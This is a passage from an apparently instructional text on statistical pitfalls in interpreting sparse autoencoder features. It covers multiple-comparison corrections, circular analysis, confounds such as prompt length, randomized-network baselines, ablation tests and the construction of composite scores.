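CKA is calculated only from two sets of activations, so a high score doesn't support any particular linear map fitted from one set to the other, though researchers sometimes cite it as if it did. In an experiment on acceptance tests, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied a random rotation to such a map. The share of variance the map explained, R², fell to about −0.96, far worse than predicting the average every time, while CKA did not change.

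An R² of −0.96 is about what an accurate map would give after a random rotation. The rotated predictions vary as much as before but no longer match their targets, so R² becomes roughly minus the ratio of the predictions' variance to the targets' variance. A high CKA suggests that a good map may exist, but a claim about a particular map needs a test of that map, such as its R² on new inputs.

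## What changes when thousands of features or layers are searched?

So far, each test has concerned one feature that the researcher chose in advance, but researchers often test every feature in an SAE dictionary and then study the strongest results. The dictionary in the GPT-2 small audit has 24,576 features. If no feature differed between the conditions, testing each one at the 0.05 level would still give about 1,229 significant results (24,576 × 0.05).

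*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Several of the model's principal components were significantly correlated with the sentiment of 300 movie-review sentences. Some of these correlations may reflect real differences in wording, since even a random network preserves some information about its input. But they are weak, and according to the paper, they would probably not remain significant after correction.

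### Bonferroni and Holm

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by testing each of m hypotheses at α/m. For 24,576 features and α = 0.05, that threshold is 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. The expected number of false positives is then at most 0.05, and the probability of at least one can't exceed the expected number.

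Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and all the earlier ones count as significant.

In a large dictionary, the Holm correction gains almost nothing over Bonferroni because its threshold rises so little as features pass. After 146 features had passed in the GPT-2 audit, the threshold had risen by only 0.6%.

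### Benjamini–Hochberg

A researcher screening a dictionary for leads may accept some false ones, provided they make up a small share of the list. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected value of this share:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

R is the number of significant results, and V is the number of those that are false positives. The ratio V/R is defined as zero when nothing is significant.

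To keep the FDR at or below q, the researcher sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank i for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

All hypotheses up to that rank count as significant, including any that missed the threshold for their own rank.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments, compared on 15 outcomes. These are the five smallest p-values, with the thresholds for α = q = 0.05:

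| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Nine outcomes are significant without correction, and three remain significant under either Bonferroni or Holm. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a fourth outcome, a reduction in deaths, is also significant.

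Benjamini–Hochberg chooses the most lenient p-value threshold at which the estimated share of false positives among the features that pass is no more than q. For example, a threshold of p ≤ 0.001 would produce at most about 25 false positives on average among 24,576 features. If 500 features pass, about 5% of them could be false, but if only 50 pass, about half could be.

The guarantee applies to the whole list, and only on average over repeated studies. Out of 200 discoveries at q = 0.05, about ten may be false. If a researcher reports only the ten discoveries with the most interesting labels, the guarantee does not apply to that selection.

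Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits a screen whose results will be tested further. *VFUSE* (2026) uses it to search 12,288 SAE features for those associated with virulence in proteins. Holm is better when a few features will be read by hand and each will be treated as a finding. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm for the GPT-2 audit because they checked every significant feature against its description.

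With either approach, the researcher must decide which tests to correct together. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 95 confirmatory tests, then to all 153 tests in the study, then to 27 tests, one for each analysis. Only 12 of its 17 headline results were stable across all three sets.

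### Correlated features and rare features

SAE features are not independent, and several may be near copies of one another. Bonferroni and Holm still limit the familywise error rate, but they are stricter than necessary. If a dictionary consisted of groups of ten identical features, there would be only about 2,458 distinct tests, and a threshold ten times as high would still limit the error rate.

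Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, where high values of one test statistic tend to accompany high values of others. Two-sided tests on SAE features need not satisfy this condition. A stricter version of the procedure is valid under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.7 for 24,576 features. Most researchers use the ordinary version, which usually works well in practice.

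Correlation also makes the number of false positives less predictable, because nearly identical features tend to pass or fail a test together. Without correction, the expected number is 1,229. Its standard deviation would be about 34 if the features were independent and about 108 if they came in groups of ten identical features.

Rare features may also be unable to pass at all. Suppose there are 50 inputs per condition and a feature is active on only a few of them, all in condition 1. An exact test gives a p-value below the Bonferroni threshold only if the feature is active on at least 18 inputs. Testing features rarer than this makes the threshold stricter for the others and cannot produce a discovery. The researcher can drop them beforehand, as long as the decision depends only on the total number of active inputs, not on which condition they came from.

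### The maximum-statistic test

A permutation test can account for correlations between features without a formula for them:

1. Compute a statistic, such as the absolute value of t, for every feature.
2. Shuffle the condition labels, recompute the statistic for every feature and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Count a feature as significant if its original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.

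Setting the threshold from the largest statistic in each shuffle limits the familywise error rate because, if no feature differs between the conditions, a false positive occurs only when the largest statistic passes the threshold. Every feature gets the same labels in a given shuffle, which preserves the correlations between features. Features that are near copies of each other barely raise the maximum, so the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's. For matched pairs, the researcher randomly flips the signs of the within-pair differences instead of shuffling labels. In either case, the researcher keeps observations from the same cluster together.

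The formula for a feature's corrected p-value is the same as for random sign flips, except that the comparison values are the shuffled maxima. If 20 of 1,000 maxima are at least as large as the feature's statistic, p is 21/1,001 = 0.021.

Calculating a separate permutation p-value for each feature and then applying Bonferroni takes far more work. With B shuffles, getting the smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), down to 0.05/24,576 requires

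$$B + 1 \ge \frac{24{,}576}{0.05} = 491{,}520$$

or about 490,000 shuffles, and even then a feature passes only if no shuffle matches its original result. The study also needs enough inputs. With 11 per condition there are 705,432 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still too high. At least 12 inputs per condition are necessary, or 20 matched pairs.

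Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer shuffles if there are many discoveries. If 100 features have the smallest possible p-value, about 4,900 shuffles are enough for q = 0.05.

The maximum-statistic test suits the same situations as Holm and is usually the better choice when features are strongly correlated. Its weakness is that all features share one threshold, so a few features with erratic statistics can raise it for the rest, as one noisy layer pair could in the Aristotelian study. Using t instead of the raw difference in means reduces this problem, because with raw differences the features with the largest activations would determine the threshold.

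### The largest effect is usually too large

Correcting p-values doesn't correct effect sizes, so the largest d in a search can be large by chance alone. Suppose a researcher tests 24,576 independent features with 20 inputs per condition, and no feature differs between the conditions. The largest d will typically be about 1.5 in absolute size, even if activations are normally distributed. A rough calculation gives 1.3, because the standard error of d is about 0.32 and the largest of 24,576 independent standard normal values is typically about 4.2 in absolute size. The exact figure is higher because some features also have an unusually small standard deviation by chance.

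More inputs reduce the problem:

| Inputs per condition | Typical largest absolute d by chance | Smallest absolute d that passes Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The last column shows why a strict correction can make published effect sizes less accurate. Suppose a feature has a true d of 1.0 and the study has 20 inputs per condition. The feature has only about a 2% chance of passing Bonferroni, and if it passes, its estimated d will be at least 1.77. The feature does differ between conditions, but the estimate is at least 77% too large.

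Filtering by effect size has the same consequence. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) tests 16,384 features and keeps those that pass Benjamini–Hochberg at an FDR of 0.001. It then removes features below a minimum odds ratio, which compares how often a feature is active in the two groups of proteins, and ranks the rest by that ratio. The strict FDR makes false positives rare, but the ratios at the top of such a ranking still tend to be too high.

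### Circular analysis

An analysis is circular when a researcher uses the same data to select something and to measure it, and the selection favors the result being measured. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues looked for this error in all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 (*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, 2009). They found it in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that all these papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

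The bias from selecting features with the test data can also be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analyzed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and made one of two kinds of judgment about them. They used all the scans to select brain locations where activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy.

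Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equally good results. When the researchers selected locations without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

Researchers make the same mistake if they pick the 100 features with the largest d on all prompts and then cross-validate a classifier that uses those features, because the test prompts have already influenced which features the classifier gets. The AUROCs for top-ranked features in the GPT-2 audit may have this problem, since the ranking seems to have used all 300 prompts. The d values for the "specialist" features in the GPT-2 and Gemma comparison would also be inflated if they were computed on the texts used to pick those features.

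Even a properly corrected search can produce circular results. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made one brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by comparing A with D, corrected for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs, because the search tended to select locations where noise had raised the response to A.

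### Selecting on one half and measuring on the other

As with difference-of-means directions, the simplest remedy is to split the inputs at random, keeping each unit of analysis whole, then select features on one part and measure them on the other. Noise that helped a feature get selected is then absent from the data used to measure it, so selection no longer inflates the effect size. A p-value from the second part needs correcting only for the number of features tested there. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) chose its candidate features on 7,063 prompts and made all its estimates on another 1,755.

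Splitting the data reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose one feature has a true d of 0.8, all the others are unrelated to the condition, and there are 100 inputs per condition. Testing all 24,576 features on all the data with a Bonferroni correction detects the real feature about 77% of the time. If the researcher instead selects the 20 strongest features on half the data and tests only those on the other half, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the real feature passes both stages about 57% of the time.

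Splitting the data also makes the estimate less precise. With 20 inputs per condition, only ten remain for measurement, and the standard error of d rises from about 0.32 to 0.45 when the true d is near zero. In a small study, it may be better to use all the data for a corrected test and note that the reported effect size is inflated.

Cross-validation recovers some of the lost power. The researcher divides the data into several parts, selects features using all but one, measures them on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The selection has to start afresh each round, so different rounds may use different features. The combined result therefore measures how well the selection procedure works, not the effect of any particular feature.

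### Choosing a layer, a token position and k

Trying several layers and reporting the best is also a form of selection. With 50 inputs per condition and no real difference between conditions, the best of 48 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.63. Correlation between neighboring layers would lower this figure, but it would still be above 0.5.

The number of possible analyses multiplies with each choice, so twelve layers, three token positions and four values of k give 144 analyses, even if the paper reports only one. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record electrical activity from the scalp and choose which time window to analyze after seeing the data. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, call this a likely cause of findings that fail to replicate. They add that researchers do it because a window fixed in advance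 can miss a real effect that occurs slightly earlier or later.

There are three sound ways to handle such choices:

- The researcher can fix them in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their layer.
- The researcher can make them on the selection half of the data and leave the other half untouched until they are final.
- The researcher can include the whole search in a maximum-statistic test, so that each shuffle tries every layer, position and k and keeps the best result.

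Combining results over several values of k is less effective. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) selects the k features that differ most between two classes of text and fits a classifier, repeating this for several values of k from 16 to 256. It then ranks features by their median position across the fits. This makes the ranking less dependent on any one k. But if all the fits use the same texts, a feature that looks strong because of noise in those texts can rank highly in every fit.

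### Knockoffs for SAE features

The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate by comparing each feature with an artificial counterpart. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied it to a small language model, Pythia-70M, to find features related to whether a movie review is positive or negative.

A knockoff must have the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but its construction can't use the labels. Let X be the centered table of activations, with one row per text and one column per feature, and let Σ be its covariance matrix. Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs by

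$$\tilde{X} = X(I-\Sigma^{-1}S) + UC, \qquad C^\top C = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

U contains random normal numbers, and S is a diagonal matrix with s in every diagonal entry. Each knockoff has the same variance as its original and the same covariances with all other features. Its covariance with its own original is the original's variance minus s, so a larger s makes the two easier to tell apart. If some features are near copies of each other, s has to be close to zero. The knockoffs then nearly equal their originals, and the method has little power.

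The next step is to fit one classifier to the originals and knockoffs together. Each feature gets a score $W_j$, the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its knockoff. If a feature adds no information about the label, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects all features with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

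$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

At q = 0.1 the method selects at least ten features or none, because the numerator is never below 1.

Enkhbayar started with 32,768 features, kept the 512 with the highest average activation and used 4,096 sentences. The method selected 129 features at q = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower. The cut to 512 did not use the labels, so it introduces no selection bias, but the result does not apply to the other 32,256 features.

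The guarantee holds for any relationship between features and labels, and for correlated features, but the knockoffs must be generated from the correct joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximates it with a normal distribution. SAE activations are mostly exactly zero and never negative, whereas these knockoffs vary continuously and can be negative. One of the selected features was active on only 5% of sentences, so its knockoff can't have resembled it closely. It is therefore unknown how well the 10% limit holds here. A researcher could check by generating artificial labels from a few known features and counting how many others the method selects.

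Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. Enkhbayar also reports a d of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected features as evidence of a clear separation, but this is circular because the scores determined which features were selected. Splitting normally distributed noise into its top quarter and the rest would give a d of more than 2.5.

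A feature that knockoffs don't select may still be related to the label. The test may have lacked power, or other features may already provide the same information. If the GPT-2 audit had used knockoffs, for example, it could have selected none of its near-identical "keys" features, even though each was strongly associated with failure. The method therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features examined are noise or spurious correlations.

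## Does a real difference mean what the study says it means?

A difference can pass every correction for multiple testing, replicate on new prompts and still reflect something other than the concept being studied. In the GPT-2 small audit, for example, the feature that best predicted failure tracked the word "keys". Such an alternative cause is a confound, meaning anything else that differs between the conditions and could produce the measured difference on its own.

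### Common confounds

Prompt length is one of the most common confounds and one of the easiest to check. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares math problems with short factual questions. A classifier given only each prompt's length separated them with about 96.5% accuracy. Matching the two sets by length lowered this to 64.75%, but a classifier using word frequencies still reached 96%. Classifiers trained on the model's activations were nearly perfect. Their accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the type of task itself, because activations also reflect vocabulary and may summarize it better than word frequencies do.

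Even small differences in length can matter. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), texts with dubious claims about research methods were 1% to 9% shorter on average than texts with plausible ones, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts length from the activation vector h, which gives a length direction w. They then removed each vector's component along it:

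$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The AUROC of their difference-of-means direction on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Much of the signal therefore does not depend on w, although length may also affect activations in ways that a linear regression misses.

Recurring words, topic, formatting and tokenization cause similar problems. If the texts in one condition all end in a question mark and those in the other all end in a period, a difference measured with last-token pooling reflects the punctuation as well as the condition.

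An easy check is to measure how accurately a classifier can identify the condition without using the model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports this check on replies written at five levels of warmth. A classifier using seven simple counts, such as the numbers of words, punctuation marks and pronouns, identified the level with 43.1% accuracy, about twice the 20% expected by chance.

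Shuffling the condition labels can't show whether a classifier's accuracy comes from the concept being studied or from differences in length and vocabulary. It breaks the labels' connection with all of these, so accuracy falls to chance even if the original result came entirely from length. Permutation tests have the same limitation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier given only short character sequences from the text.

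### Matching, crossing and stratifying

The most direct remedy is to match the inputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as an ordinary request, keeping the topic the same and the style and length similar. Matching can't remove the wording that marks a prompt as a test, because that wording defines the contrast, so the direction may represent phrases such as "benchmark" instead of a belief about being tested.

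If two properties usually occur together, a factorial design includes every combination of them. Suppose a feature has these average activations:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 8 | 7 |
| Casual format | 3 | 2 |

Most studies compare only benchmark questions with casual requests, which gives a difference of 8 − 2 = 6. The full table shows that evaluation accounts for 1 of those 6 units and format for the other 5.

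Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One classifier learned from benchmark questions and length-matched user prompts only, and another learned from all four combinations. These are the shares of prompts each classified as evaluation:

| Prompts | Trained on two combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
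| Lines of dialogue from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first classifier relied on format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on it.

The second classifier's success is harder to interpret. The dialogue and the user prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the datasets. Also, nothing in a single line of dialogue shows that it comes from a test, and Devbunova describes these prompts as only a proxy. But a user's question rewritten with four answer options looks like a test, even though it came from a user.

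Rewriting can also introduce new confounds. Some rewritten prompts accidentally included answers, and before Devbunova removed them, the first classifier labeled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

A researcher who can't balance the conditions in advance can instead divide the inputs into similar groups, called strata, and report the difference within each. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of long texts and 20% of short ones in both conditions. If 75% of the texts in condition 1 are long, compared with 25% in condition 0, the feature is active on 65% of texts in condition 1 and 35% in condition 0. This gap of 30 percentage points disappears within each length group.

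### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether SAE features that distinguish reasoning from other text respond to reasoning or to its typical wording. They sampled 1,000 texts each from a collection of mathematical step-by-step reasoning, a collection of general step-by-step reasoning, and ordinary web text, all cut into 64-token pieces. They then selected the 100 features with the largest d between reasoning and web text.

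The study has 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of seven model layers with each of the two reasoning collections, six use other models, and two rank the features by other measures. The average d of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main 14 and was as low as 0.602 in the others.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or adding a common three-token phrase, and kept the one with the largest effect. Added up over the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, the results were:

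| Effect of inserting tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| d of 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| d of 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Smaller or not significant | 26% |

The share of features with a d of at least 0.2 ranged from 45% to 90% across these configurations, and from 43% to 96% across all 22. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because each comparison used 500 texts per condition. But the only baseline was untouched web text, so some features may have responded to out-of-place words in general. Inserting random words would have tested this.

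A significant response can also be much weaker than the response to real reasoning. In one configuration, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, about a third of the way to the 144.2 for reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages.

The next stage examined up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature to more than half its maximum activation on reasoning text, and paraphrases of reasoning that should bring it below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations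 or the 126 in the others as genuine reasoning features.

One feature, for instance, was active on travel directions that began with a purpose and continued with "first" and "then", but inactive on reasoning without that structure.

The result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks. The study did not run the procedure on features with a known meaning, so we don't know whether any feature could pass. Some counterexamples are also debatable. Instructions for crossing a mountain pass arguably involve planning. One paraphrase turned a passage in which the writer works out how to answer a question about AI research into a plain statement about current trends, so a feature that tracked deliberation should be inactive on the paraphrase.

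Ma and colleagues limit their claim to individual features selected for their difference in activation. Reasoning could still be spread across many features, or a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning. Ma and colleagues recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test further.

They also suggest why SAEs might favor cues. Suppose a reasoning text adds a fixed cue of length 1 and variable content of typical length 1 to the activation vector. The content is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its standard deviation along each is only 0.1. If the sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps 64% of its squared length and the content keeps about 1%. This model is idealized, but it shows how an SAE could represent the word "wait" well and the surrounding reasoning poorly.

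### Comparison with a randomized network

Some differences between conditions are already present in the input and would appear in almost any network. One way to find them is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

The dead-salmon demonstration with 300 film-review sentences used a randomized version of BERT. Besides the uncorrected correlations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. Unlike the correlations, this result would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, because it reflects real differences in wording between positive and negative reviews, even though the network did not learn them.

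The proposed test randomizes the network many times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts how many randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one. The same formula used for random sign flips converts this count into a p-value, so 20 randomized networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05.

Three experiments, each using 100 randomized networks, gave different results. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks. Later layers showed an upward trend, so the test may have lacked power. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks.

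The last experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the locations of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomized ones, but the difference at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations because scores varied so little across the randomized networks.

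A researcher comparing conditions can likewise calculate d in the trained network and in randomized ones. If d is 1.0 in the trained network and 0.9 in the randomized ones, training has added little to the difference.

The right randomization depends on the claim being tested. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the layers tests whether the layers contribute anything. Rotating the activations is useless if the difference-of-means direction is recomputed afterward, because the direction rotates with them and d stays the same.

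Clear feature labels don't rule out this problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, and each description was scored by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, trained and randomized networks often got similar scores, even though their features differed. Features in randomized networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers.

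*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, and a multiple-comparison correction addresses only part of one:

| Failure | Does the correction help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Yes, with false positives from a search | More data, repeated runs |
| Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No | Reporting how poorly it fits |
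| Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | No | More varied interventions |
| The measurement does not match the claim | No | Randomized networks and other specific nulls |

### Does an enriched feature affect the model's output?

A stronger claim is that a feature contributes to the model's behavior on a concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests how often a strong association supports this claim, using SAEs for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The concept for each feature is the next token most enriched when the feature is active:

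$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{token comes next} \mid \text{feature active})}{P(\text{token comes next})}$$

An enrichment above 4 counted as a pass. The researchers tried four kinds of null feature in each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. They were easy to reject, since the real features used to make the noisy versions had enrichments of 137 to 187 and the noise removed nearly all of it.

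The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each layer. On separate text, they ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. They measured how much this raised the model's prediction error on the associated token and on other tokens, then compared the two increases:

$$S = \frac{\text{increase on the associated token} - \text{increase on other tokens}}{\text{standard error of this difference}}$$

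The feature had support if S was above 1.96 and the error on the associated token had risen. Each feature also had three controls from the same layer, with similar activity but different associated tokens. Each control was given the same test, using the original feature's token.

Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features that had enough data and a suitable control, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The control rate is so low partly because it comes from a majority vote among three controls. With one control per feature, it is 2%, which is about what chance would produce with a threshold of 1.96 and still far below 45%.

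Enrichment is therefore evidence of what a feature does, but it is no guarantee, because slightly more than half of these strongly enriched features failed the ablation test.

The exact share is less certain than the contrast with the controls. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 across the four layers, and it falls to 0.31 if the untestable features count as unsupported. The researchers also changed several parts of the analysis after seeing a first run, but that run gave a similar result, 0.46 against 0.07.

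### What ablation adds, and why a null result is ambiguous

A difference in activation shows that a feature varies with the condition. Ablation can show that the model's output depends on the feature, which is much closer to what most researchers want to claim.

Interventions need controls too, because disturbing a network often damages its output. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their candidate features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. The largest fall, 24 points, is not minimal, although they describe the changes across their benchmarks as "minimal or harmful". That fall is also weak evidence about reasoning, because amplifying an unrelated feature equally strongly might have had the same effect.

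An ablation with *no* effect is harder to interpret. The feature may play no role, but the network may also have another way to produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
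| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two components can each produce the output alone, removing only one of them doesn't change the output. Researchers have seen this kind of compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect. It could explain the failed ablation in the GPT-2 small audit.

The last row suggests a complementary test, activating a feature where it is normally inactive. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that this test supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but the activation test had no matched controls, so some of the extra support may come from general disturbance. Neither test supported 30% of the features.

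A null result can also come from an insensitive test. To check for this, the researchers used the model's gradients to choose directions that should affect the prediction of a given token, then ablated them. In the two Pythia-160M layers, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the enriched features, so low sensitivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation there, although features with weaker effects than these directions would be harder to detect. In one Pythia-410M layer, the test detected just 7% of the directions, and removing a direction usually harmed other predictions more than the intended one. A failed ablation in that layer is very weak evidence that a feature has no role.

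A null result from an ablation is more convincing if the same test detects a known effect of similar size, and if removing the feature's near copies at the same time also changes nothing. Even then, some other pathway may compensate. We know which interventions reveal the redundancy in the two-component example, but finding such interventions in a large network, where the backup pathways may depend on the input, is still an open problem.

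## How can several measures be combined into one score?

A study may produce an effect size, a feature overlap, a cosine similarity and an ablation result for the same two conditions. A table keeps all of these numbers and is easy to read when there are only a few conditions. A single score, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, always discards information, so a researcher needs a reason to compute one.

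*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 SAEs on a range of metrics but did not combine the metrics into one score, because the best SAE depended on the task and a single number would have hidden the tradeoffs. A single score is more useful when something has to be ranked or chosen automatically. For example, a table of 24,576 features is too long to read, and a program that searches for the best steering strength needs one quantity to maximize.

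Policy analysts have also long argued over whether to combine measures of national competitiveness or sustainability into a single index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that such an index can hide a serious failing in one component, but it doesn't try to settle the argument. Much of its advice on building an index also applies to scores computed from activations.

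### What the score should mean

The researcher first has to decide what a high score would mean, because a score meant to show that the conditions differ needs different components from one meant to show that a feature affects the output.

The components must then be aligned so that a higher value is better for all of them or worse for all of them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured eleven side effects of steering, some of which were better when high and others when low. They replaced the success rate of jailbreak attacks with one minus that rate, and converted signed bias scores to negative absolute values, since bias in either direction is bad. Finally, they subtracted the steered model's result from the unsteered model's, so that a positive number always meant damage.

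The chance baseline needs the same care, because "chance" can mean opposite things. It usually means that the conditions do not differ when the measure is Cohen's d, but that two sets are unrelated when the measure is the Jaccard index J. If a high score is meant to show that the conditions differ, its zero point should be the overlap between two samples from the *same* condition.

In the largest Pythia model studied by Makou and colleagues, circuits for words of different frequency had a J of 0.366. Simply reversing this gives 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, which looks like a large difference. But repeated extractions from the same frequency band had a J of only 0.385, and chance was 0.014. On a scale from "same condition" to "unrelated", the difference is

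$$\frac{0.385-0.366}{0.385-0.014} \approx 0.05$$

### Four ways to put components on one scale

Adding a d of 2.9 to a cosine of 0.3 would make d dominate the sum just because it has a wider range, so the components first need to be on the same scale. There are four common ways to do this.

Suppose five features have AUROCs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.98. The table shows the scaled value of the feature at 0.56, first with these AUROCs and then with the top feature at 0.58 instead of 0.98.

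| Method | Calculation | Top feature at 0.98 | Top feature at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | (value − mean) / standard deviation | −0.30 | 0.63 |
| Min-max | (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Rank | Position from the bottom | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed anchors | (value − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With z-scores and min-max scaling, one feature can greatly change another's scaled value. Min-max scaling is especially sensitive to outliers because it sets the scale using only the minimum and maximum. It can also stretch tiny differences in a component that hardly varies to fill the range from 0 to 1.

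Ranks resist outliers, but they treat a gap of 0.02 and a gap of 0.42 as equal. They also change when the researcher adds or removes features.

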